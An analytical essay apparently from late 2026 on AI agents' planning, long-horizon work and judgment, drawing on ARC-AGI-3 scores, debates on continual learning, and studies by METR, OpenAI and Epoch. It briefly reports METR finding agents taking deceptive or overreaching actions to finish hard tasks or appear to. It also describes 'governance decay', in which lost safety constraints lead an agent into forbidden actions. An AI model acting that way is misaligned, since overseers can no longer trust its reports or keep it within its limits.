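The second objection is mathematically correct and invalidates the results for those problems. It doesn't explain the failures on the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves, though it could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model's training data contained few river-crossing solutions of that size, which is similar to Kambhampati's point about retrieval.

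The models were already failing at eight to ten disks, which weakens the objection about output limits, because solutions of that length fit within the 64,000 tokens that the Apple researchers allowed. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. At ten tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, 12 need about 41,000, and 13 need about 82,000. Reasoning uses tokens too, so the real limit is somewhat lower. Lawsen's estimate put the limit lower because it let the required output grow with the square of the number of moves. He later said that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

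The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, which helps to explain why the failure looked so sudden. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a perfect solution is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with 12. On a chart of success against the number of disks, performance appears to collapse even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed. This explanation applies to Tower of Hanoi but not to the early mistakes in river crossing.

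In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both disputed puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so output length was no longer a limit, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When they restricted the river-crossing test to solvable problems, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The Apple paper was therefore partly right about Tower of Hanoi but badly wrong about large river crossings.

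Later systems passed the point of collapse. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, without tools, produced a valid 1,729-step plan for operating a lift, which is longer than the 1,023 moves needed for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution came from a small model, with voting used to choose each move. Shojaee and colleagues measured a real limit of early 2025 models, but their broader suggestion that it was a fundamental barrier has not held up.

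The models' failure on Tower of Hanoi also mostly reflected a limit on execution. The procedure for solving the puzzle is common in programming textbooks, and giving it to the models made no difference, so they didn't fail for lack of a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes the same distinction between planning and execution in choosing its test problems. It calls length a poor proxy for difficulty, because a long plan may repeat a simple pattern while a short Blocksworld plan can involve goals that interfere with each other.

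### Games that come without rules

All of these puzzles give the model the rules in advance, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026, does not. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to experiment to work out what the shapes are, what the actions do and how to win, and then plan. The games get harder from level to level.

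The score depends on the number of actions taken as well as on success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more actions than this baseline. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

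The scores below are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup uses the company's own memory features.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
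| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

(The November figures for the standard setup come from two of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.)

GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more trial and error than people to solve games. It found that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

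### The argument over the adapted setup

The 99.9% score announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* drew an immediate objection. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared this score, from an adapted setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months. TNW also noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result in the standard setup. With reasoning off, the memory features presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

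François Chollet had already said what he considered fair on his benchmark when OpenAI first complained about the official setup in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different companies' models could then be tested under unequal conditions, but thought this acceptable as long as the companies reported the settings and the cost. The adapted scores count under that rule, though ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard setup.

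The adapted score is more useful for judging whether AI can plan in unfamiliar situations, because the memory features contain nothing about the games and a company that gives an agent a month-long project will let it keep its records. The standard score better measures how well a model selects what to write down without help.

Chollet's rule would exclude several earlier systems that reached similar scores on the public games. Zeng and colleagues' software had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, it scored about 99% with two unmodified Claude models. That figure uses the better of two runs for games where the first went badly.

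*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) offers a more informative comparison because it varied how much the agent relied on a program that predicts the effects of moves. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could ask a helper to build or repair the program scored 88.5%. When the software instead repaired the program automatically after every wrong prediction, the predictions became much more accurate but the score dropped to 83.1%. A program can predict the effect of every move correctly without showing what the goal is or whether consulting the program would improve the next move. LeCun's case for world models concentrates on prediction, and this result suggests that a planner needs more than an accurate predictor.

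In a later round with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and two other recent models, every setup averaged at least 98.7%, even the one in which the agent built no program. Agents that built programs still used fewer actions. The cost of a perfect score fell from $2,986 with Claude Opus 5 to about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol in under four months. This weakens the argument that language models can plan only at great expense, at least for games of this size.

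Teams outside the largest companies have also built systems with this ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.6%, and that all the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

### What Chollet and Marcus made of it

Chollet has long held that AI systems should be judged by how efficiently they learn new skills rather than by how many they already have. At the end of 2025, the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* said that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).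 The two statements are compatible if the recent gains came mainly from training after pretraining and from reasoning while the model is in use. Citing Chollet as a skeptic about timelines without the September statement would omit his revised forecast.

Marcus took the result as support for his long-standing argument that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. Astra had built such a model in its notes on the games, recording positions, mechanisms and planned moves in a compact code of its own. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and said the key question was how robust the ability is. That question is reasonable, but the result also undercuts the stronger skeptical claim that language models need a separate symbolic component, since Astra wrote its notes without one.

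ARC Prize says that Astra's score is meaningful progress but not proof of AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The games are also short. In ARC Prize's tests, people attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each. An agent that can learn unfamiliar games of this length has met an objection about novelty that skeptics pressed hard in March 2026, but the games don't test whether it can remember what it learned for a month.

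## Whether long projects require learning on the job

An agent that learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes can keep nearly everything it has found out in its context window. A project of several months produces far more than that, and some of the best-known doubters of short timelines think today's systems will fail at such projects because they can't learn from the work as they do it. The missing ability is usually called continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. The argument goes like this:

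1. A project of months depends on knowledge that nobody has until the work is under way, such as what a client dislikes or why an earlier design failed.
2. A deployed model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so it can't absorb this knowledge as a person would.
3. Written notes and long context windows are poor substitutes.
4. AI systems will therefore be unreliable at long projects until somebody solves continual learning.

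Experts disagree about how much new knowledge a long project requires and how much of it a model can pick up by reading, without changing its weights. Almost everyone accepts that the weights of today's agents are fixed while they work. Amodei, who thinks continual learning may turn out to be unnecessary, agrees that today's agents don't learn continuously.

### Patel's complaint and Karpathy's

Patel made the argument in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, which also contains his forecasts. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast and rated language models five out of ten at jobs like tidying transcripts and picking clips. The score bothered him less than his inability to raise it with feedback. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who must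 then play Charlie Parker without having practiced.

When he interviewed Amodei eight months later, Patel put models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips. His complaint was the same, but the models had improved without learning anything from him, because their developers had replaced them with better ones. A person who starts at five and improves every month will overtake a model stuck at seven, but that may not matter if the model's replacement starts at nine.

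Andrej Karpathy treats continual learning as one of several things agents lack. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that they also lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input and couldn't use a computer properly. The page for his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is still a decade away*, gives model collapse as a reason why language models can't learn as people do. Model collapse is the loss of variety in a network that trains on its own output, which would be a problem for an agent that tried to learn by reviewing its own records. Yet Karpathy said in February 2026 that coding agents had begun to work. Their weights were still fixed, so by his account agents can become useful for some work without continual learning.

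### What Sutton thinks is missing

Richard Sutton's objection, which is more basic than a lack of memory, is that language models have no goals. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025), that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, no action is better than any other, so a system can't tell from experience whether it acted well. Patel replied that a model will predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the prediction is wrong, since nothing in it changes as a result.

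Learning from consequences is also how Sutton thinks a system can pursue a distant goal. Patel asked how anyone could learn from a reward that comes once in ten years, such as the sale of a start-up. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent learns a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the long-term reward from situation $s$. After each step to a new situation $s'$, with immediate reward $r$, it corrects the earlier prediction:

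$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The bracket measures the surprise. Suppose a founder thinks the company has a 10% chance of success, then signs a large customer and thinks it has a 15% chance. The five-point rise reinforces whatever led to that customer, years before there is any money.

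Sutton also argues, in what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any training to cover every client, colleague and company in advance, so an agent has to learn about the ones it works with on the job.

The claim that language models have no goals fits models trained only to predict the next token better than it fits the agents of 2026, which developers also reward for completing tasks. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, but said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the real world have to be learned. Rewarding agents during training doesn't affect his point about frozen weights, because the rewards stop before customers get the model. An agent that reads an error message and tries something else has responded to a consequence of its action. Whether that counts as learning depends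 partly on how the word is defined, but whether the agent retains the lesson three months later is a factual question.

None of this makes Sutton a pessimist about AI. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. (David Silver, Sutton's former student, worked on the Go program AlphaGo.)

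Sutton held the same view in 2026, when he and another former student, Khurram Javed, discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one new example can damage what it learned earlier. Sutton called this "totally curable". He wants every weight to have its own learned step size, so that a new example changes a few weights and leaves most almost unchanged. He would also keep adding randomly initialized units to the network, because ordinary training uses up the random variety it starts with.

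Javed doubts that these methods would work on an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn during its original training. The two hope to have continual learning working in large networks within a couple of years. They have a company to promote, so their timeline deserves somewhat less weight. But if they are roughly right, Sutton's objection rules out today's models for long projects without implying that reliable systems are far off.

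### How an agent works past the end of its context window

A long-running agent starts with its instructions, a goal and perhaps some files of notes. Every command, result and step of reasoning adds text to the context window. As the window fills, the scaffold has the model summarize the older text, deletes that text, and continues with the instructions, the summary and the most recent steps. In June 2025 Patel described Claude Code as doing this about every 30 minutes. Files the agent has saved to disk, such as code or a log of decisions, remain intact but help only if the agent opens them again.

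Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long-horizon agents, sort the first failures by where an agent carries what it knows.

| How far the work extends | How the agent remembers | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Within one context window | The whole history stays in view | The model overlooks material, especially away from the beginning and end |
| One task, many windows | Summaries, files, handovers to other agents | Details disappear at each summary or handover |
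| Many tasks or sessions | Memory stores, skill libraries, retrained weights | Old or irrelevant entries interfere with current ones |

Summaries easily lose the reasons for decisions. Patel complained that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary recorded the change but not the reason for it. The losses also accumulate. If each summary had a 99% chance of keeping a given detail (an invented figure) and the agent summarised every half hour, a detail from the start of a 40-hour run would have a 45% chance of surviving all 80 summaries. If the chance per summary were 95%, that would fall to under 2%. Storing the detail in a file that the agent rereads after every summary avoids this problem, but someone has to recognise early in the run that the detail will matter.

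Drift from the goal can begin in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe research on "governance decay", in which summaries silently drop safety constraints from the start of a run. Suppose an agent is told never to touch the billing database. For days no step involves the database, so a summary written to help with the current task leaves the order out as irrelevant. When the agent later reaches a step that the order would have forbidden, it has no record of the order. Drift differs from falling accuracy because an agent can carry out every step well while pursuing a slightly different goal from the one it was given.

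A larger memory store doesn't solve this by itself. Chen and colleagues report a test in which seven systems, most of them built to retain information, averaged 27.9% accuracy on questions about facts buried among competing ones. Accuracy fell as later information revised those facts. In another test, reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated, well before the store was nearly full.

### Learning by reading

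Amodei replies that a model can learn much of what a job requires inside its context window. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he compared this to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He said that it "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses when combined with the broad knowledge from training. He wasn't certain, and he also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two.

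Amodei drew his evidence from software, saying that its unfamiliarity with a company's code was not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel objected that code is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this supports his position, because a model can read in one sitting what a new employee takes six months to learn.

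Both points seem right. If so, whether a long project requires learning on the job depends on how much of the job is written down. In a software migration, most past decisions have left some trace in the code, though the reasons for them aren't always recorded. A video editor's sense of what Patel and his audience like may not be written down anywhere, so an agent would have to work it out from old edits and by asking.

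The volume of text is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Someone who spent every working day for six months reading at 250 words a minute would read about 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. That is about 20 times the million-token window Amodei had in mind. He calls longer windows an engineering problem, because developers have to train models on longer texts and fit the data the model keeps on every token into the chips' memory. Patel pointed out that people report worse performance with very long windows. Amodei attributed this to companies serving models at greater lengths than they had trained them for.

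The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI agents on most useful tasks. In a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he suggested that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

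Events since then partly support him. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose from about two hours when he wrote to about 40 hours by November 2026, and this did not require continual learning. However, a capable newcomer could do METR's tasks, so the trend is much weaker evidence about work that depends on knowing a particular workplace well.

### Retraining and handing over

Developers could also update the weights often enough to approximate continual learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the same essay, cited the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a company adds a round of training on data from real work every week and eventually every day. Javed says Cursor already does something like this with its Tab and Composer models, which it updates on data from many users. Large batches protect the model against forgetting, but they also average over all the users whose data they contain.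 Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. Cursor's method can teach a model what programmers in general prefer, which isn't the knowledge that models lack according to the argument.

Greenblatt thought that a modest amount of training on Patel's own examples would probably make models good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made such training easy to do. That may be true of clips and transcripts, where examples are plentiful, but a one-off project provides few examples to train on until it is nearly over.

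Kokotajlo also replied that he expected AI systems to automate AI research first and then invent continual learning themselves, so an advance one might otherwise expect in 2032 would come in the year research was automated. This argument works only if AI research can be automated without continual learning. AI research involves many short experiments with measurable results, which helps his case, but a good researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying is the kind of knowledge Patel has in mind.

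Patel (2025) argues the other way in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asking why labs pay to train models in skills like using Excel if they expect a system that learns on the job. Amodei told him that the aim is for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. He compared this to GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could then continue patterns it had never seen. This reasonably explains the practice, but it doesn't show that the model will generalise to one employer's unwritten habits.

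A project can also continue beyond any single agent's run if each agent does part of the work and leaves notes for the next. Patel's saxophone example is a good argument against this approach when the skill can't be put into words. In software, the approach already works to some extent, as Cursor's browser and migration projects showed. Chen and colleagues report that such teams can fail when the work is split so finely that an agent gets guidance that doesn't fit its step, or when agents with different roles end up behaving almost identically.

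### What very long runs have shown

Vending-Bench, a simulation from 2025, put a model in charge of a vending-machine business for runs of more than 20 million tokens, about as much text as the six months of reading calculated above. Backlund and Petersson report that the capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly related to when the context window filled up.

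This counts against the view that memory is the main problem. If forgetting had caused the meltdowns, one would expect them to cluster after the context window filled. The results look more as if the models had a small chance of going badly wrong at any time and then failed to recover. These models are now old, so how often they melted down is weak evidence about current ones. More recently, experimenters have put AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These trials are closer to real work than a simulation, but much harder to repeat and score.

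Vending-Bench measures whether an agent stays coherent, but not whether it improves. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), by Asawa and colleagues, measures improvement in six fields, including software, database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training, such as an opponent's strategy. In a talk for AI Engineer (2026), Asawa gave the example of a data engineer who has to discover how the tables in an unfamiliar database relate to each other. A person uses those discoveries in later work, while an agent with no memory has to make them again every time.

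*Continual Learning Bench* scores both performance and "gain", the part of performance that comes from experience. It found that agents often drew too much from what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than leaving the history in the context window. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, which covers 301 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average gain of 0.241 both with its history left in context and inside Claude Code, but Claude Code cost about a quarter more.

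Frozen models therefore learn something from experience, and the simplest method works best for sequences of about 50 tasks. This favours Amodei's reply over the hope that better note-taking will be enough. These models were from the first half of 2026, but newer ones still have the problem. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) ran eleven frontier model variants through a fixed sequence of office-style tasks, freezing their weights but carrying forward their saved notes and tools, and concluded that continual learning was still a key challenge.

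### Day 100 against day 1

Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers, out of about 1,500, that test whether doing one task makes an agent better at the next. The newer benchmarks show how to run such a test. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 subtasks. An agent does each stream once in order, saving and revising its own skills along the way, and once with every subtask on its own. If $p_n$ is its success rate on subtasks around position $n$, the quantity of interest is

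$$\Delta_n = p_n^{\text{in order}} - p_n^{\text{on its own}}$$

If $\Delta_n$ grows with $n$, the agent is accumulating experience. If it stays near zero, the agent is starting over each time, and if it is negative, the agent's notes are making its performance worse. *MetaClaw* (2026) makes the design more like a job. It has 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, during which user feedback changes the rules. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the design to machine-learning research. Each task is a full cycle of forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a solution on a fixed budget, so it is the most relevant of these designs to OpenAI's automated researcher.

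A test on a real project, with both agents and people, could settle the dispute. On day 100, four workers would get the same new tasks: an agent that has been on the project from the start, a fresh copy of it with the project's files but none of the first agent's notes, an engineer who has also been there for 100 days, and an equally good engineer who has just arrived. If Patel is right, the experienced engineer should do much better than the new one and better than both agents, while the two agents should differ little. If Amodei is right that reading can replace most experience, the fresh agent should come close to the experienced engineer after reading the files, and a small gap between the two agents would not be a concern.

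The result would probably depend on the project. The fresh agent would have its best chance with a software migration, because so much of the project's history is in the code. Six months of editing Patel's videos would be a much harder test.

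## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgment

Editing Patel's videos would also be harder to score than a software migration. A program can test whether migrated software still runs, but it can't tell whether a cut improved an interview. METR built its trend mostly from tasks that a program can check. Optimists who use that trend to predict an automated researcher or office worker have to assume that the ability carries over to work that needs judgment, perhaps after a delay.

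Skeptics doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over to work that needs judgment, because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring a great many attempts. Tests can score code within minutes, but a choice of research direction may take six months to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says the central question about METR's latest results is whether such success carries over. The newsletter Understanding AI had raised the same question in April 2026 about benchmarks in general, since most use self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. If the skeptics are right, training has made agents much better at the work that takes up most of a project's hours, but only a little better at the few choices that decide whether the project was worth doing.

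An optimist can answer that checkable tasks require judgment too. An agent that spends a week debugging a complex system must decide hundreds of times what to try next, and training rewards it when those decisions lead to a fix. How far that judgment carries over to choices that no test scores is an empirical question, and METR, OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI all published relevant evidence in the autumn of 2026.

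### Where the ten-minute AGI was

In 2025, before this evidence was available, the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI's essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asked why AI had automated so little if it could do hour-long tasks. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people were still writing their own.

The essay's main answer was that a time horizon applies to a particular kind of task. It uses an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who applied similar reasoning to chess. Chess computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones would have horizons of decades, though the essay acknowledges that this depends on a speculative conversion of chess ratings into human time. Yet a chess computer in 1992 could not have done a day's office work. The example is a good reason not to treat a horizon as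 a general level of skill. It is weaker evidence that skill at one kind of task won't carry over to others in today's models, because those chess computers could only play chess, while a model that repairs software can also draft emails.

Horizons also differed widely among computer tasks. OSWorld is a set of simple chores, such as changing a setting, that typically took people under two minutes. People completed about 73% of them and the best AI system of the time completed a little over 40%, so a model with an hour-long horizon in software failed at most of them.

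The essay's second answer was that horizons are much shorter when measured at high success rates. Its third was that real tasks come bundled with others. To answer an email about a job, an assistant has to know whether its user wants the job and when the user is free. To follow up on an in-person conversation, it has to know what people said. Writing the text is the easy part, and the rest depends on the kind of knowledge that Patel says models can't pick up at work.

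Epoch AI concluded that the doubling time was more informative than the one-hour figure. On that view, the optimists' forecast largely holds if messier work improves at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Alongside the longer software tasks, METR included some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. This is a fair sample of early work on a research project, because a badly conceived evaluation can run perfectly and still produce no useful information. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and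 did worse than people.

The same account is more encouraging about evaluation design. METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff, or the two findings would contradict each other. So judgment of this kind has improved, but these verbal ratings don't give a doubling time to compare with software tasks, where horizons grew roughly tenfold in about the same year. The improvement could be slow or fast, depending on how far below the bar the models started.

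Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on the tests.

METR had found a similar split earlier in the year, when it assessed the strongest internal models at four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that when progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Its examples are finding security holes, making programs faster, and rebuilding an existing program without seeing its source code. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating what an adversary would do. METR based this partly on eight open-ended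 challenges, including working out how to mimic sunlight.

The assessment also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. The lack of an automatic check is therefore a problem for supervision as well as training, because when nobody can quickly score a piece of work, a manager has to rely more on the agent's own account of it, and that account is least trustworthy on hard tasks.

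### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

A company can also study how well agents do the work its own staff give them. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second study of this kind, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimated how often agents completed a request without human intervention, and sorted the requests by how long they would have taken a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
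|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures, which show large gains in seven months. They also mean that in October, the month after OpenAI announced it had built a research intern, agents were finishing only about one in three half-day to full-day tasks by themselves. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI's models did worse on requests from employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks were easier to do and to verify.

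OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. As people learn what agents are good at, they delegate more of it, and the success rate rises even if the models haven't improved. But they also delegate vaguer and harder work as they come to trust agents, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's September study found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so the second effect is real, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

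The measurement has other weaknesses. In the September study, OpenAI left out requests when its AI classifier was uncertain of the outcome, and these probably include many of the requests that needed the most judgment. The November study used an updated method, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of requests to watch a training run for problems and on 25% of requests to write the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. Serving code is extremely easy to check, because it either returns the right output quickly or it doesn't, so the agents' poor results on it don't fit a simple division between checkable work and work that needs judgment. Perhaps those requests were much longer, or the code may touch so many other systems that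 an agent can't see everything it might break. Either way, part of the shortfall at OpenAI must come from something other than the difficulty of scoring.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. These are impressions from people inside one company, but like METR's graders, they describe the agents' judgment as improving but weaker than their coding.

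The agents are still useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. A researcher who knows what a good result looks like can discard the agents' failures, but a company that removed the researcher would have to accept those failures.

### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would, and were graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a verdict of "not yet" from the October round, which tested six models on 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1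 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capability.

Work that scores 65% may still be unusable. For example, an editor can't publish a research article whose conclusion doesn't follow from its data, even if the data are sound. But when work counts only if it meets every requirement, a model can improve a lot before its pass rate rises much, and the rate can then rise quickly. Suppose that a piece of work must meet ten requirements and that a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it will produce acceptable work about once in 74 attempts. At 95%, it will do so 60% of the time. Real requirements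 aren't independent, so the true change would be less sharp. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence about what agents could do in November 2026 but poor evidence about how long the shortfall will last. It also comes from 11 tasks at one small organisation.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on the job. Designers set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to match what an employer expects of a person. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, companies sometimes train their models specifically for the benchmarks. All three would make scores overstate real ability, but the third weakens the optimists' case most because it would also make scores rise faster than real ability.

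### A ratio of thirty-three

The writer Ramez Naam estimated the size of the shortfall by comparing two estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, one extrapolated from benchmarks and one from real use inside a company. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. It was 41 times the internal figure for Google, which had published comparable data in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam concludes that the best-known charts in AI are "badly misleading" about what agents can do and how fast they are improving.

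For the benchmark side, he took each model's score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and converted it to a METR time horizon. A second calculation replaced the company's own model with a reconstruction of the whole frontier on 1 September 2026. That gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures in his first calculation, the converted horizons for the companies' own models were about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

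Twelve minutes sounds implausibly short for agents that complete nearly half of all three-hour tasks, but it fits OpenAI's published percentages. With the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as its length, the October results give METR's success curve a slope of

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(0.46) - \operatorname{logit}(0.35)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

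The same curve then has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success at OpenAI changes only gradually with task length.

METR found in November that the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours. Its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put the current 80% horizon between 7 and 10 hours. Naam's benchmark figure of 6.6 hours is slightly below that range, so the 33-fold ratio is reasonable and, if anything, a little low. The 133-fold ratio is much harder to defend because it relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which would normally go with a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far beyond anything METR has measured.

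### Objections to the ratio

Naam lists three objections that critics had raised. The first is that the capability index may be the wrong measure to convert, since it covers much more than software. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee notes that Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and only 164 on software. Converting its overall score would therefore overstate its software horizon. The error is probably small, because Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by four points overall after about two months. The two-point gap is therefore roughly a month of progress, or a factor of 1.2 at METR's latest doubling time. Naam can also point to a comparison that doesn't use the index. The 80% horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. This shows that the scenario was too fast for real work at these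 companies, though METR's own results are a better test of whether its trend carries over.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied, but public models give little support for a lead of that size. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October, while Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's lead in software was larger, but three points is a factor of about 1.3 by the same rough conversion.

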